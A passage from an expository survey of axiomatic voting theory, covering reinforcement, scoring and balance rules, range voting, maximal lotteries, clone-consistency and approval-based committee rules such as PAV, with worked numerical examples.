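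The Kemeny rule can be described as a *mean* rule or, as earlier, a median rule, depending on which distance one uses. The squared distance between two corners of the cube is four times the swap distance between the rankings, so the same rankings minimise both sums. In *Voting with rubber bands, weights, and strings*, Cervone, Dai and Gnoutcheff (2012) describe a physical model in which a rubber band connects each voter's point to a movable marker, which comes to rest at the average. A voter far from the consensus has a more stretched band and pulls harder. It is hard to judge whether this rewards extremism, because "far" refers to a position in a space that we chose for convenience.

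Zwicker's later *Universal and Symmetric Scoring Rules for Binary Relations* also allows cycles as outcomes. A ballot gives an outcome one point for each pairwise comparison on which they agree and subtracts one for each on which they disagree. If every pattern of comparisons is a possible outcome, this scoring rule follows the majority on each pair, and reinforcement is compatible with an abstract form of Condorcet's principle. Restricting the ballots and outcomes to rankings gives the Kemeny rule. Other restrictions give plurality, approval voting and the Borda mean rule. The conflict that Young and Levenglick found therefore depends on which outcomes are available, and a cycle is not an available outcome for a committee that has to fill a post.

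Without neutrality, Zwicker needed another axiom to characterise such rules, and used *connectedness*, a strong form of continuity, alongside reinforcement. Connectedness implies a discrete version of the intermediate value theorem, roughly that the result cannot change from one outcome to another without a tie on the way. The count with irrational weights lacks this property, because the winner changes from *a* to *b* without a tie as votes for *b* replace votes for *a*.

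Zwicker obtains the *rational mean neat rules*, a wider class than the closely related mean proximity rules. The average ballot still determines the outcome, but the flat borders between outcomes need not come from distances to a set of points. Myerson's coloured cards show why this wider class is necessary.

Where neutrality does make sense, adding it back can make a mean proximity rule easier to store. With ten alternatives, such a rule needs a position for each of 3,628,800 rankings. Lahaie and Shah proved that if a rule for rankings is neutral and uses the same points for ballots and outcomes, one can choose the points so that renaming the alternatives is a linear transformation of the space. In $k$ dimensions, about $k^2$ numbers are then enough to store all the positions.

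### Points that are not ordinary numbers

Pivato instead dropped continuity, first in a working paper of 2011 and then in the published version of 2013. The set of possible ballots may now be infinite. Pivato proved two results:

- A rule satisfies reinforcement if and only if it is a *balance rule*, which compares alternatives in pairs as in Myerson's second step.
- If the rule also satisfies a form of neutrality, it is a scoring rule whose points come from a *linearly ordered abelian group*.

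Such a group is a collection of quantities that one can add, subtract and compare, where adding the same quantity to both sides of a comparison never changes which side is larger. Ordinary numbers are one example. Pairs of numbers are another, if we compare the first numbers and use the second only to break ties. Thus $(1, 0)$ is larger than $(0, 1000)$, and the second number behaves like Smith's infinitesimal points. A theorem of Hans Hahn implies that every such group consists of lists of ordinary numbers compared in this way, though the lists may be infinitely long.

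Suppose each voter approves some alternatives and marks one of them as a favourite. Approvals decide the election, and favourites break ties. A favourite gets $(1,1)$, any other approved alternative gets $(1,0)$ and the rest get $(0,0)$. If 1,000 voters approve *a* and *b* and all mark *a* as their favourite, the totals are $(1000, 1000)$ for *a* and $(1000, 0)$ for *b*, so *a* wins. If one more voter approves only *b*, its total rises to $(1001, 1)$ and *b* wins.

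This example makes a better case for continuity than plurality with second places as the tie-break, where the large electorate was evenly split on its first choice. In this example, everyone in the large electorate has *a* as their favourite, and a single voter overrules them. A defender of the rule can reply that all 1,000 also approved *b*, and that the rule treats approval as infinitely more important than favour. *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* points out that *Archimedean* axioms in decision theory exclude this kind of infinite importance.

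The table combines these results with Myerson's. All the rules in it satisfy reinforcement and anonymity, and the result in the third row assumes that every alternative can win alone.

| Neutrality | Continuity | What a ballot contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Points that are ordinary numbers | Approval voting |
| Yes | No | Points that may be lists of numbers | Approval voting with favourites as tie-break |
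| No | Yes | Balances that are ordinary numbers | The coloured cards |
| No | No | Balances that may be lists of numbers | The coloured cards with ties broken alphabetically |

Dropping neutrality therefore changes more than dropping continuity does. With points, each alternative has a total that does not depend on its rivals, so deleting a losing alternative still leaves a ranking of the others. With balances, there may be no such ranking. If *d* withdrew from the election with coloured cards, an even split would leave no winner among *a*, *b* and *c*.

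Majority margins are balances too, since each ballot adds 1 or −1 to the margin between two alternatives. But every alternative in a Condorcet cycle has a negative balance against another. A balance rule allows such a cycle only if some alternative outside it wins, and majority margins do not guarantee that.

### Range voting

Myerson's theorem leaves open which ballots voters should have. *Formal utilitarianism and range voting* (Pivato 2014) answers this with two further axioms. The first is *maximal expressiveness*, where one rule is at least as expressive as another if it offers all the other's ballots and gives the same results when voters use only those. The second excludes *minority overrides*, which a rule admits if a single voter can always change the outcome (*Marcus Pivato's characterization of range voting*).

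Range voting is the most expressive rule that satisfies these conditions along with anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Myerson's axioms make the rule a scoring rule with ordinary numbers as points. If a ballot could give one alternative an arbitrarily large lead over another, one voter could overturn any result, so there must be a limit to the lead. By neutrality, the limit is the same for every pair. We can choose the units so that the limit is 1, and add a constant to each ballot's points so that they all lie between 0 and 1. The most expressive rule allows every such ballot. If we permit overrides, voters may write down any numbers. Pivato calls this *formal utilitarian voting*, and under it a voter can decide the election by writing large enough numbers.

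For approval voting, Ceron and Gonzalez used a condition called *no single voter overrides*, which has a similar name to Pivato's but is logically independent of it. They consider theirs much stronger because it applies to every election, whereas Pivato requires only that some election be safe from a single extra voter.

Pivato's theorem does not determine how grades become points, since squaring every grade before adding leaves the possible contributions to the totals unchanged. Macé's conditions on grades do determine this. Gaertner and Xu (2012), in *A general scoring rule*, instead fix the points in advance. Their voters sort the candidates into $n$ categories worth $n$ points down to 1. They characterise the rule by a monotonicity condition and a cancellation property, without using reinforcement.

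Maximal expressiveness is also the easiest of Pivato's axioms to reject. A ballot with more options takes more effort to fill in, and strategic voters may leave most of the options unused.

### The same axioms for evidence

These theorems can also apply to ballots that do not come from voters. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2003), in *Inductive Inference*, consider a predictor who ranks possible events, or theories, by how plausible they are given past cases. Each case acts as a ballot, and the remembered cases together form the profile. Their *combination* axiom is the pairwise form of reinforcement. If two separate bodies of evidence each favour *x* over *y*, then the combined evidence also favours *x* over *y*.

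They add an Archimedean axiom, which corresponds to continuity, and replace neutrality with a *diversity* axiom. Diversity requires that, for any four events and any ordering of them, some collection of cases leads the predictor to rank them in that order. Like Myerson's condition on ties, it ensures that the comparisons between different pairs fit together. It follows that each case gives each event a number, its degree of support, and that the predictor ranks events by their total support.

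A familiar example is ranking theories by likelihood. If a theory assigns probability $p$ to a case, the case's support for the theory is $\log p$. Adding this support over independent cases gives the logarithm of their joint probability, so the theory with the most support is the one that makes the observed cases most probable.

A preference for simple theories is harder to include. In *Simplicity and likelihood*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010) add to each theory's log-likelihood a fixed number that can be interpreted as a measure of the theory's complexity. This conflicts with the combination axiom. Suppose a simple theory starts 5 units ahead of a complicated one, and each of two sets of data favours the complicated theory by 4. The simple theory is ahead by 1 on each set alone, but behind by 3 on the two combined. A voting rule that requires an amendment to lead by at least six votes violates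 reinforcement in the same way.

The combination axiom can also fail for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Suppose one theory is that all the balls in an urn have the same colour, either red or blue with equal probability, and another is that half are red and half are blue. Ten red draws, with each ball put back, favour the first theory, under which they have probability ½ rather than 1 in 1,024. Ten blue draws favour it just as strongly, but the twenty draws together refute it. Both sets of draws support the theory that the balls have one colour, but they support different colours, much as two districts can choose the same winner while otherwise voting differently. If we replace the first theory with two, "all red" and "all blue", each set of draws favours a different one and the conflict with the axiom disappears.

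## Reinforcement with lotteries, 2016 to 2026

Condorcet's principle conflicts with reinforcement when the outcome is a set of winners, but not when it is a ranking, as the Kemeny rule shows. A third kind of outcome is a *lottery*, which gives each alternative a probability of winning. Population-consistency, the first half of reinforcement, then requires that if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, the combined electorate choose it too.

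The best-known rule of this kind is *random dictatorship*. It draws one ballot at random and elects its top alternative, so each alternative's probability of winning is its share of first places. Another rule, *maximal lotteries*, uses the majority margins instead. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015, published in *Econometrica* in 2016), Brandl, Brandt and Seedig proved that maximal lotteries is the only rule that satisfies population-consistency and treats groups of similar alternatives consistently.

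### A game between two parties

In a two-party game, each party adopts one alternative as its platform. A party's payoff is the majority margin of its platform over its rival's. The table shows the payoffs of the party that chooses the row, for the nine voters from the section on the Kemeny rule (four *abc*, three *bca* and two *cab*).

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 3 | −1 |
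| *b* | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| *c* | 1 | −5 | 0 |

The game is *zero-sum*, because one party gains what the other loses, and *symmetric*, because both have the same options. Every fixed platform loses to some other one, so a party does better to randomise. Let $M_{ij}$ be the margin of alternative $i$ over alternative $j$. A lottery that gives each alternative $i$ the probability $p_i$ is *maximal* if no platform beats it on average:

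$$\sum_i p_i M_{ij} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every alternative } j.$$

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a lottery exists, and linear programming finds one quickly.

Suppose that *a* beats *b* by $x$, *b* beats *c* by $y$ and *c* beats *a* by $z$. The conditions for $j = a, b, c$ are

$$z p_c \geq x p_b, \qquad x p_a \geq y p_c, \qquad y p_b \geq z p_a.$$

Together they give $p_c \geq \tfrac{x}{z} p_b \geq \tfrac{x}{y} p_a \geq p_c$, so all three inequalities must be equalities. The probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are therefore proportional to $y$, $z$ and $x$, in each case the margin between the other two alternatives. For the nine voters, the probabilities are 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9.

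This can have odd effects. If one *abc* voter and one *bca* voter join, *b*'s lead over *c* grows from 5 to 7 and the other margins stay the same. The probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* become 7/11, 1/11 and 3/11, so *b*'s chance falls although its only changed comparison improved. The change benefits *a* because *c*, the only alternative that beats *a*, is now weaker. Brandt (2022) notes in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons* that a larger lead for *b* over *c* can never lower *b*'s probability *relative to* that of *c*, and here the ratio stays at 1 to 3.

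If there is a Condorcet winner, it wins with certainty, because it beats on average any lottery that gives another alternative a chance. The maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd, but there may be several when the number is even. If two voters report opposite rankings, for example, every margin is zero and every lottery is maximal.

The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965. Peter Fishburn arrived at the idea independently and studied it in more detail in 1984. Brandt lists later rediscoveries, including one in machine learning, where the lottery picks training opponents for game-playing programs.

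### Merging electorates

Population-consistency follows directly from the definition. If the same lottery is maximal for two electorates with margins $M$ and $M'$, then for every $j$

$$\sum_i p_i (M_{ij} + M'_{ij}) = \sum_i p_i M_{ij} + \sum_i p_i M'_{ij} \geq 0,$$

so it is maximal for the combined electorate.

The earlier proof that no Condorcet rule satisfies reinforcement does not work for lotteries. Its six voters in a balanced cycle now elect each alternative with probability 1/3, while the three voters who join them elect *a* with certainty. The two groups have no lottery in common, so reinforcement does not apply.

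As with the Kemeny rule, someone may object that the axiom fails to apply just when it is needed.

| | Ballots | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 3 *acb*, 3 *cba*, 2 *bac* | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second district | 3 *abc*, 2 *bac* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Together | 3 *acb*, 3 *cba*, 4 *bac*, 3 *abc* | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*a* is the most likely winner in both districts but has no chance in the combined vote. A defender of the rule can answer that the first district did not clearly choose *a*, since five of its eight voters prefer *b*. If *a* were certain to win in both districts, it would also win the combined vote.

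Maximal lotteries violate the second half of reinforcement, but only at ties. The even lottery is the only outcome for the cycle *abc*, *bca*, *cab*, and also for the opposite cycle. When the two electorates are combined, all margins are zero, so every lottery is maximal, whereas full reinforcement would allow only the even one. If the combined electorate has an odd number of voters, its maximal lottery is unique, so the second half of the axiom follows from the first.

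### Clones

Borda's rule elects *b* when three voters report *abc* and two report *bca*, but *a* wins by 3 to 2 if *c* is absent. Every voter ranks *c* just below *b*, so *b*'s supporters can win by nominating a slightly worse version of *b*. Under plurality, a candidate similar to *b* can take first places from *b* and make *b* lose.

Alternatives are *clones* if they are next to each other on every ballot. Two axioms deal with them:

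- *Cloning-consistency:* adding clones of *b* does not change the probabilities of the other alternatives.
- *Composition-consistency:* in addition, the clones share *b*'s probability in the proportions that the rule would give them if no other alternatives were available.

In the next example, *b* and *b′* are clones.

| Number of voters | 2 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | a | b |
| Second | b′ | b | b′ |
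| Third | b | b′ | a |

Without *b′*, random dictatorship gives *a* and *b* a probability of 1/2 each. Without *a*, it gives *b* 2/3 and *b′* 1/3, because four of the six voters prefer *b* to *b′*. Composition-consistency therefore requires probabilities of 1/2 for *a*, 1/3 for *b* and 1/6 for *b′*. But with all three alternatives, nobody ranks *b′* first, so random dictatorship gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0. It satisfies cloning-consistency but fails composition-consistency, since this result does not depend on how the supporters of *a* rank the two clones.

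Maximal lotteries satisfy both axioms. In the example, *a* and *b* are tied, so any division of the probability between them is maximal, and *b′* gets none because a majority prefers *b* to it.

Neither axiom protects against new alternatives that are not clones. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which two of three voters prefer *a* to *b*, so *b* has probability 0. When a third alternative is added that beats *a* and loses to *b*, with all pairwise margins equal, *b*'s probability rises to 1/3.

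### The conflict without lotteries

Brandl and colleagues proved that no social choice function satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency if ties must be rare. Without the condition on ties, a function can satisfy both by electing every alternative except those that all voters rank below the same other alternative.

The proof uses six small electorates in which *a* and *b* both win.

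| Ballots | Reason |
|---|---|
| *abc*, *bca*, *cab* | The three alternatives are in identical positions |
| *abc*, *cba* | *a* and *b* are clones, tied with each other and with *c* |
| *acb*, *bca* | *a* and *c* are clones, tied with each other and with *b* |
| *bac*, *cab* | *a* and *c* are clones, tied with each other and with *b* |
| *abc*, *bca* | *b* and *c* are clones, and *b*, the better one, ties with *a* |
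| *acb*, *bac* | *a* and *c* are clones, and *a*, the better one, ties with *b* |

By population-consistency, *a* and *b* also both win at every combination of these electorates. The six profiles are linearly independent, so their combinations fill a solid region of the six-dimensional space of profiles, and ties are therefore not exceptional.

By Young's theorem, only scoring rules and their tie-breaking variants satisfy anonymity, neutrality and full reinforcement. The new result requires only the first half of reinforcement, so it also covers rules outside that class.

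### Why only maximal lotteries remain

The 2016 theorem concerns rules that return a set of lotteries at every profile, where a profile records the *fraction* of voters with each ranking. It assumes that any mixture of two acceptable lotteries is also acceptable, that the rule follows a unanimous vote between two alternatives, and that every profile has profiles with a single outcome arbitrarily close to it. It also assumes *upper hemicontinuity*, which means that if a sequence of profiles converges, and lotteries chosen at those profiles converge too, then the rule chooses the limit lottery at the limit profile. Under these assumptions, only maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency and composition-consistency.

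*Step 1. Neutrality follows from cloning.* To exchange the names *a* and *b* in an election between the two, we add a clone *c* of *a* and a clone *d* of *b*. By cloning-consistency, *a* and *c* together have the probability that *a* had alone. If we then remove *a* and *b*, *c* has the probability that *a* had originally, and *d* has *b*'s. Repeating this with *b* as the clone of *c* and *a* as the clone of *d* completes the exchange. The same method works for any renaming, as long as there are enough spare alternatives.

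*Step 2. Two alternatives.* Suppose a fraction $r$ of the voters prefer *a* to *b*, and the rule chooses *a* with probability $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Consider an election in which a fraction $r$ of the voters report *abc* and the rest report *cba*.

- If we treat *a* and *b* as clones, the pair gets $\lambda$ against *c*, and *a* gets the share $\lambda$ of that, so its probability is $\lambda^2$.
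- If we treat *b* and *c* as clones, *a* must have a probability that the rule allows it against *b* alone.

So $\lambda^2$ is also an acceptable probability for *a* against *b*. Repeating the argument gives $\lambda^4$, $\lambda^8$ and so on, and continuity then gives 0. The same argument starting from *b*'s probability gives 1 for *a*, so every lottery is acceptable. This excludes random dictatorship, where $r = \lambda = 2/3$ would have to equal 4/9.

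Such a complete tie can occur only at $r = 1/2$. If it also occurred at, say, $r = 0.6$, neutrality would require one at 0.4, and population-consistency would extend it to every value in between. A similar argument shows that the minority's alternative never wins. With two alternatives, the rule is therefore majority rule, which May had derived from positive responsiveness instead.

*Step 3. No other lottery is possible.* Suppose the rule chose a lottery that some alternative *w* beats on average. We can replace alternatives with tied clones until all those with positive probability are equally likely. For example, probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5 become five probabilities of 1/5. We then average over renamings and add suitable electorates to get profiles where *w* is the Condorcet winner but the rule still chooses an even lottery.

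Such profiles exist arbitrarily close to the profile with one voter for each ranking. The rule also chooses this even lottery at many profiles whose margins form balanced cycles. Population-consistency then requires it to choose the lottery throughout a solid region spanned by both kinds of profile. But near the profile with one voter for each ranking, the axioms also require the rule to choose the Condorcet winner. The rule therefore has at least two outcomes at every profile in part of this region, which contradicts the assumption about ties.

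*Step 4. The rule chooses every maximal lottery.* Step 3 settles all profiles with only one maximal lottery. If a profile has several, then for any corner of the set they form, we can mix in a small second electorate so that the only maximal lottery is that corner, or approaches it as the second electorate's share shrinks to zero. By continuity, the rule must also choose that corner at the original profile. The other maximal lotteries are mixtures of the corners, so the rule chooses them too.

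Brandl and colleagues see the theorem as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Population-consistency is the main axiom behind Borda's rule, and the rule that results from the theorem always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Anyone who wants the second half of reinforcement to hold at ties still has to give something up.

### Ordinary electorates

Using fractions of voters builds anonymity and homogeneity into the notation. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) proved the theorem for whole numbers of voters, which makes it easier to compare with results such as Young's. They kept anonymity in the notation, stated homogeneity as a separate assumption, and replaced the condition on ties with *resolvability*. This requires that if there are several outcomes, adding some single voter leaves only one. Under maximal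 lotteries, *any* additional voter is enough, since the number of voters becomes odd.

Their continuity axiom is weaker than upper hemicontinuity and than Myerson's version:

$$\text{if } f(nR + R') = \{p\} \text{ for every } n \geq 1, \text{ then } p \in f(R).$$

Suppose one voter prefers *a* to *b* and another prefers *b* to *a*. If we take any number of copies of this pair and add one more supporter of *a*, then *a* wins with certainty. The axiom therefore requires "*a* with certainty" to be among the outcomes for the original pair.

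The 2016 version allowed only rational probabilities, because the cloning in step 3 works only with them. The new version allows any real probabilities. Brandl and Brandt show that if a rule ever chose a lottery that is not maximal, it would also, in some case, choose a non-maximal lottery with rational probabilities, which the 2016 argument rules out.

They also examined which assumptions the theorem needs. Dropping any one of those in the table allows another rule.

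| Assumption dropped | A rule that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Population-consistency | Maximal lotteries computed from the cubes of the margins |
| Composition-consistency | Random dictatorship |
| Resolvability | All lotteries at every profile |
| Faithfulness | Maximal lotteries for the reversed ballots |
| Continuity | Only the interior of the set of maximal lotteries |
| Mixtures of outcomes are outcomes | Only the maximal lotteries with rational probabilities |

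The rule with cubed margins violates population-consistency only when there are at least four alternatives. With three alternatives, the lottery for a cycle determines the ratios of the margins, with or without cubing, so two cycles with the same lottery differ only in scale.

The theorem also requires an infinite supply of possible alternatives. For any finite supply of five or more, Brandl and Brandt report a rule that satisfies the axioms but sometimes adds non-maximal lotteries with irrational probabilities. With four or more, another rule omits some maximal lotteries. Neither construction works in the 2016 framework, where it remains open whether a finite supply is enough and whether mixtures are needed. In the new framework, the open question is whether homogeneity can be dropped. Population-consistency already implies half of homogeneity, since an outcome for one electorate must also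 be an outcome for two copies of it.

### Majority or proportionality

A second theorem in the 2026 paper replaces composition-consistency with cloning-consistency and a form of Condorcet's principle, which requires that if an alternative loses to no other, choosing it with certainty is acceptable. Only maximal lotteries satisfy these two axioms and population-consistency, if lotteries with rational probabilities determine the set of outcomes. Random dictatorship satisfies all the conditions except Condorcet's principle.

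Suppose 49 voters report *abc*, 49 report *cba* and two report *bac*. Random dictatorship elects the compromise *b* with a probability of 2%, while the maximal lottery elects *b* with certainty because *b* beats each rival by 51 to 49. But when there are only two alternatives and voters split 51 to 49, random dictatorship gives the minority's choice a 49% chance of winning and the maximal lottery gives it none.

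Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that random dictatorship is the only anonymous rule that never elects an alternative everybody considers worse than a particular other one and never lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot. No rule based on majorities therefore has both properties. Under maximal lotteries, a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot, though not when there is a Condorcet winner.

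### The same axioms for games

Since maximal lotteries are optimal strategies in a game, one may ask whether similar axioms apply to games in general. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can gain by changing only their own. Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, derived it from three axioms:

- *Consistency:* if players use the same strategies in two games, they also use them when a coin toss decides which game they are in and they must choose before the toss.
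- *Consequentialism:* if two of a player's actions always lead to the same payoffs for everyone, the player may divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one of them changes nothing else.
- *Rationality:* an action that is better than all others, whatever the opponents do, has a positive probability.

Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that satisfies these axioms and gives an answer for every game. Like maximal lotteries, it is consistent because a change of strategy that gains nothing in either of two games also gains nothing on average.

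The theorem rules out selecting only the more plausible equilibria. One popular selection, *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium, keeps those that survive small mistakes by the players. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) points out that it violates consistency. Brandl and Brandt also proved that if a solution concept approximately satisfies slightly different versions of the axioms, its outcomes are approximately Nash equilibria. These results assume that players randomise independently. If players can coordinate through a shared signal, the same axioms allow several solution concepts, according to *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026).

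This theorem and the ones about voting do not imply each other. Majority margins produce only symmetric zero-sum games, and clones on the ballots need not be equivalent as platforms. In the example with six voters, *b* and *b′* are clones, but *b* beats *b′* by two votes.

### Letting chance decide

Many people would refuse to choose a president by lot. *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) reports that, in its author's experience, most voters strongly dislike random dictatorship because they cannot check that the draw was fair and do not want minorities to have a chance of winning. The author considers only the first reason justified.

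The second has little force against maximal lotteries, which need a random draw only when there is no Condorcet winner or there is a tie. Brandl and colleagues cite evidence that most political elections do have a Condorcet winner. In simulations with 15 voters and preferences based on distance, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner ranged from 98% for three alternatives to 59% for fifty. When there is no Condorcet winner, every alternative loses to some other alternative by a majority, and a fixed rule for choosing among them may also look arbitrary to the losers.

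Brandl and colleagues accept that lotteries would be highly controversial in an important national election. They recommend lotteries for small decisions that a group makes often, such as where to have lunch, since good and bad luck then even out. They also suggest reading the probabilities as shares of a budget or of broadcasting time. That reading suits random dictatorship better, because if 51 of 100 listeners prefer jazz to folk music, the maximal lottery gives jazz all the airtime rather than 51 percent of it.

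For repeated decisions, *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) also offers an answer to the worry about a rigged draw. It describes an urn of balls, each labelled with the name of an alternative. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, and the alternative that voter prefers becomes the round's decision. The voter then relabels the losing ball with the winner's name and returns both balls to the urn. Occasionally someone picks a ball at random and gives it a random label, so that no alternative disappears permanently.

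With enough balls and rounds, and rare enough random relabelling, the urn selects each alternative about as often as a maximal lottery prescribes. Nobody has to collect rankings or compute anything, and voters can watch the draw. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, so the procedure is no use for a single election, and before then it can select an alternative when everyone prefers another.

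Chance can also improve a voting rule's worst case. Suppose voters and alternatives have positions in some space, voters prefer closer alternatives, and the rule uses only the voters' rankings. The rule's *distortion* is the largest possible ratio of the winner's average distance from the voters to the best alternative's average distance.

If half the voters prefer *a* and half prefer *b*, a deterministic rule must pick one, say *b*. But *a*'s supporters may be located at *a*, and *b*'s supporters halfway between the two. The voters' average distance to *b* is then 3/4 of the distance between *a* and *b*, while their average distance to *a* is 1/4 of it, a ratio of 3. Choosing by coin toss reduces the ratio to 2.

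No rule without chance can guarantee a distortion below 3 in general. Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, achieves 5/2 by using a maximal lottery with probability 1/2 and a second lottery otherwise. In the second lottery, each alternative's score starts as its share of first places, and every voter steadily lowers the score of their least preferred remaining alternative. Each alternative is then chosen with probability proportional to its average score over time.

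The mixture violates Condorcet's principle, since it still elects *b* about 13% of the time when 60% of voters prefer *a* to *b*. A supporter of majority rule would have to accept this to prevent a nearly indifferent majority from always overriding a minority that cares more.

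## Committees, judgements and intervals, 2016 to 2026

When voters elect a council or draw up a shortlist, the outcome is a *committee*, a set of $k$ candidates chosen from $m$. With ten candidates and three seats, there are 120 possible committees. That is too many to expect voters to rank, so a rule must evaluate each committee using what voters report about single candidates.

### Ranked ballots

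If voters rank the candidates, a committee's position on a ballot is the set of places its members hold. On the ballot *abcd*, for example, the committee of *a* and *d* holds places 1 and 4. A *committee scoring rule* gives points to each possible set of places and ranks the committees by their totals. The points must respect *dominance*, which means that a committee gets at least as many points as another if its best member is placed at least as high as the other's best, its second-best at least as high as the other's second-best, and so on.

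Suppose that three voters report *abcd*, two report *dcba*, and there are two seats.

| Rule | Points from each ballot | *a* and *b* | *a* and *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single non-transferable vote | 1 if the committee contains the top candidate | 3 | 5 |
| Bloc | 1 for each member in the top $k$ places | 6 | 5 |
| $k$-Borda | The Borda points of all members | 17 | 15 |
| Chamberlin–Courant | The Borda points of the best-placed member | 11 | 15 |

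Bloc and $k$-Borda elect *a* and *b*, whom the majority likes best, while the other two rules elect each camp's favourite, *a* and *d*. Dominance does not decide between these committees, because it favours *a* and *b* on the three *abcd* ballots but *a* and *d* on the other two.

Piotr Skowron, Piotr Faliszewski and Arkadii Slinko proved the counterpart of Young's theorem in *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules*. Among rules that rank all committees of a given size, only committee scoring rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality, continuity, the pairwise form of reinforcement and *committee dominance*. The last axiom requires the rule to rank *W* at least as high as *W′* if *W* dominates *W′* on every ballot. Young needed no such axiom because his scoring rules may give more points to lower places.

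The 2016 workshop version of *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* assumed a second new axiom, *committee neutrality*. Under this axiom, the comparison between two committees stays the same when members of one committee swap places on a ballot, as long as both committees keep the same sets of places. The later version does not assume this axiom.

The extra axiom was tempting because ordinary neutrality is weaker for committees than for single candidates. Renaming the candidates can turn any pair of them into any other pair, and Young's proof relies on this. However, no renaming turns the committees *ab* and *ac*, which share a member, into *ab* and *cd*, which do not. Ordinary neutrality therefore does not require a rule to treat the two comparisons alike.

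To get around this, Skowron and colleagues first study *decision rules*, which compare committees two at a time and may produce cycles. Anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity imply that such a rule gives points to *pairs* of positions, much like the balances in Myerson's proof. Induction from Young's theorem then shows that each committee has its own score if the comparisons never form a cycle and satisfy dominance.

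### Approval ballots

Approval ballots are more common in the recent literature on committees. An *ABC scoring rule*, short for approval-based committee, gives a committee $s(x, y)$ points for each voter who approves $x$ of its members and $y$ candidates in total. More approved members never mean fewer points. If $s$ does not depend on $y$, the rule is a *Thiele rule*, after the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele, who proposed the class in 1895. Three Thiele rules stand out:

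- *Multi-winner approval voting:* $s(x) = x$.
- *Proportional approval voting (PAV):* $s(x) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1x$.
- *Approval Chamberlin–Courant:* $s(x) = 1$ if $x \geq 1$.

All three give no points for $x = 0$. *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (Lackner and Skowron, 2017) compares them on an election with 100 voters and three seats. Sixty-six voters approve *a*, *b* and *c*, 33 approve only *d*, and one approves only *e*.

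| Committee | Approval voting | PAV | Chamberlin–Courant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 198 | 121 | 66 |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | 165 | 132 | 99 |
| *a*, *d*, *e* | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Approval voting elects the three most popular candidates and leaves 34 voters without a representative. PAV gives the larger group two seats and the smaller group one. Chamberlin–Courant maximises the number of voters with at least one representative, so the two groups and the lone supporter of *e* get one seat each.

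An *ABC ranking rule* ranks all the committees. Lackner and Skowron proved, in a paper whose journal version appeared in 2021, that such a rule is an ABC scoring rule if and only if it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement, continuity and *weak efficiency*. Weak efficiency requires that *W* rank at least as high as *W′* if no voter approves any member of *W′* who is not in *W*. Lackner and Skowron conjecture that continuity again only rules out breaking ties with a second scoring rule.

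### What party elections decide

These axioms allow many choices of $s$. Lackner and Skowron narrow them down using *party-list profiles*, in which the candidates form separate parties and each voter approves exactly the candidates of one party.

Many parliaments use the *D'Hondt method* for such elections. It assigns seats one at a time. For each seat, it divides each party's votes by one more than the number of seats the party already has, and gives the seat to the party with the largest result. If four parties have 42, 28, 21 and 9 votes and there are ten seats, the parties get 4, 3, 2 and 1 seats. *D'Hondt proportionality* requires a rule to elect exactly the committees that this method allows, including those from every way of breaking ties.

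PAV is the only ABC scoring rule that satisfies this axiom. To see where its fractions come from, suppose that $x$ voters support a party with at least $x$ candidates, one voter supports a party with a single candidate, and there are $x$ seats. When the large party has $x - 1$ seats, its value for the last seat is $x/x = 1$, the same as the small party's. Both ways of filling the seat must therefore win. Setting $s(0) = 0$ and $s(1) = 1$, their totals are equal only if

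$$x\,s(x) = x\,s(x-1) + 1, \quad\text{so}\quad s(x) = s(x-1) + \tfrac1x .$$

In the full proof, Lackner and Skowron add a third party to fill any remaining seats. They also vary the size of the large party to show that the number of candidates on a ballot makes no difference.

Two similar axioms select the other two rules. The first requires every committee of approved candidates to win when at least $k$ candidates are approved and none has more than one approval. It leaves only multi-winner approval voting. The second requires some winning committee to include a member of each of the $k$ largest parties, which leaves only Chamberlin–Courant and the rule under which all committees always tie.

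Even a much weaker proportionality requirement forces a rule to be close to PAV. *Lower quota* requires that a party with a share $\alpha$ of the votes get at least $\lfloor \alpha k \rfloor$ seats if it has enough candidates. To satisfy this for large committees, the step from $s(x-1)$ to $s(x)$ must lie roughly between $\tfrac1x$ and $\tfrac{1}{x-1}$.

This argument depends heavily on reinforcement. A sequential rule devised by the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén also satisfies D'Hondt proportionality but violates reinforcement. Someone who wants proportional parliaments and has no strong views on merging electorates can therefore choose either rule.

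### Choosing winners without ranking the losers

Most elections need only the winning committee, which raises the question of whether the same theorem holds for rules that return a set of winning committees. These rules provide less information. If *W* and *W′* both lose, the outcome does not show which came closer, and reinforcement does not apply to two electorates with no winning committee in common.

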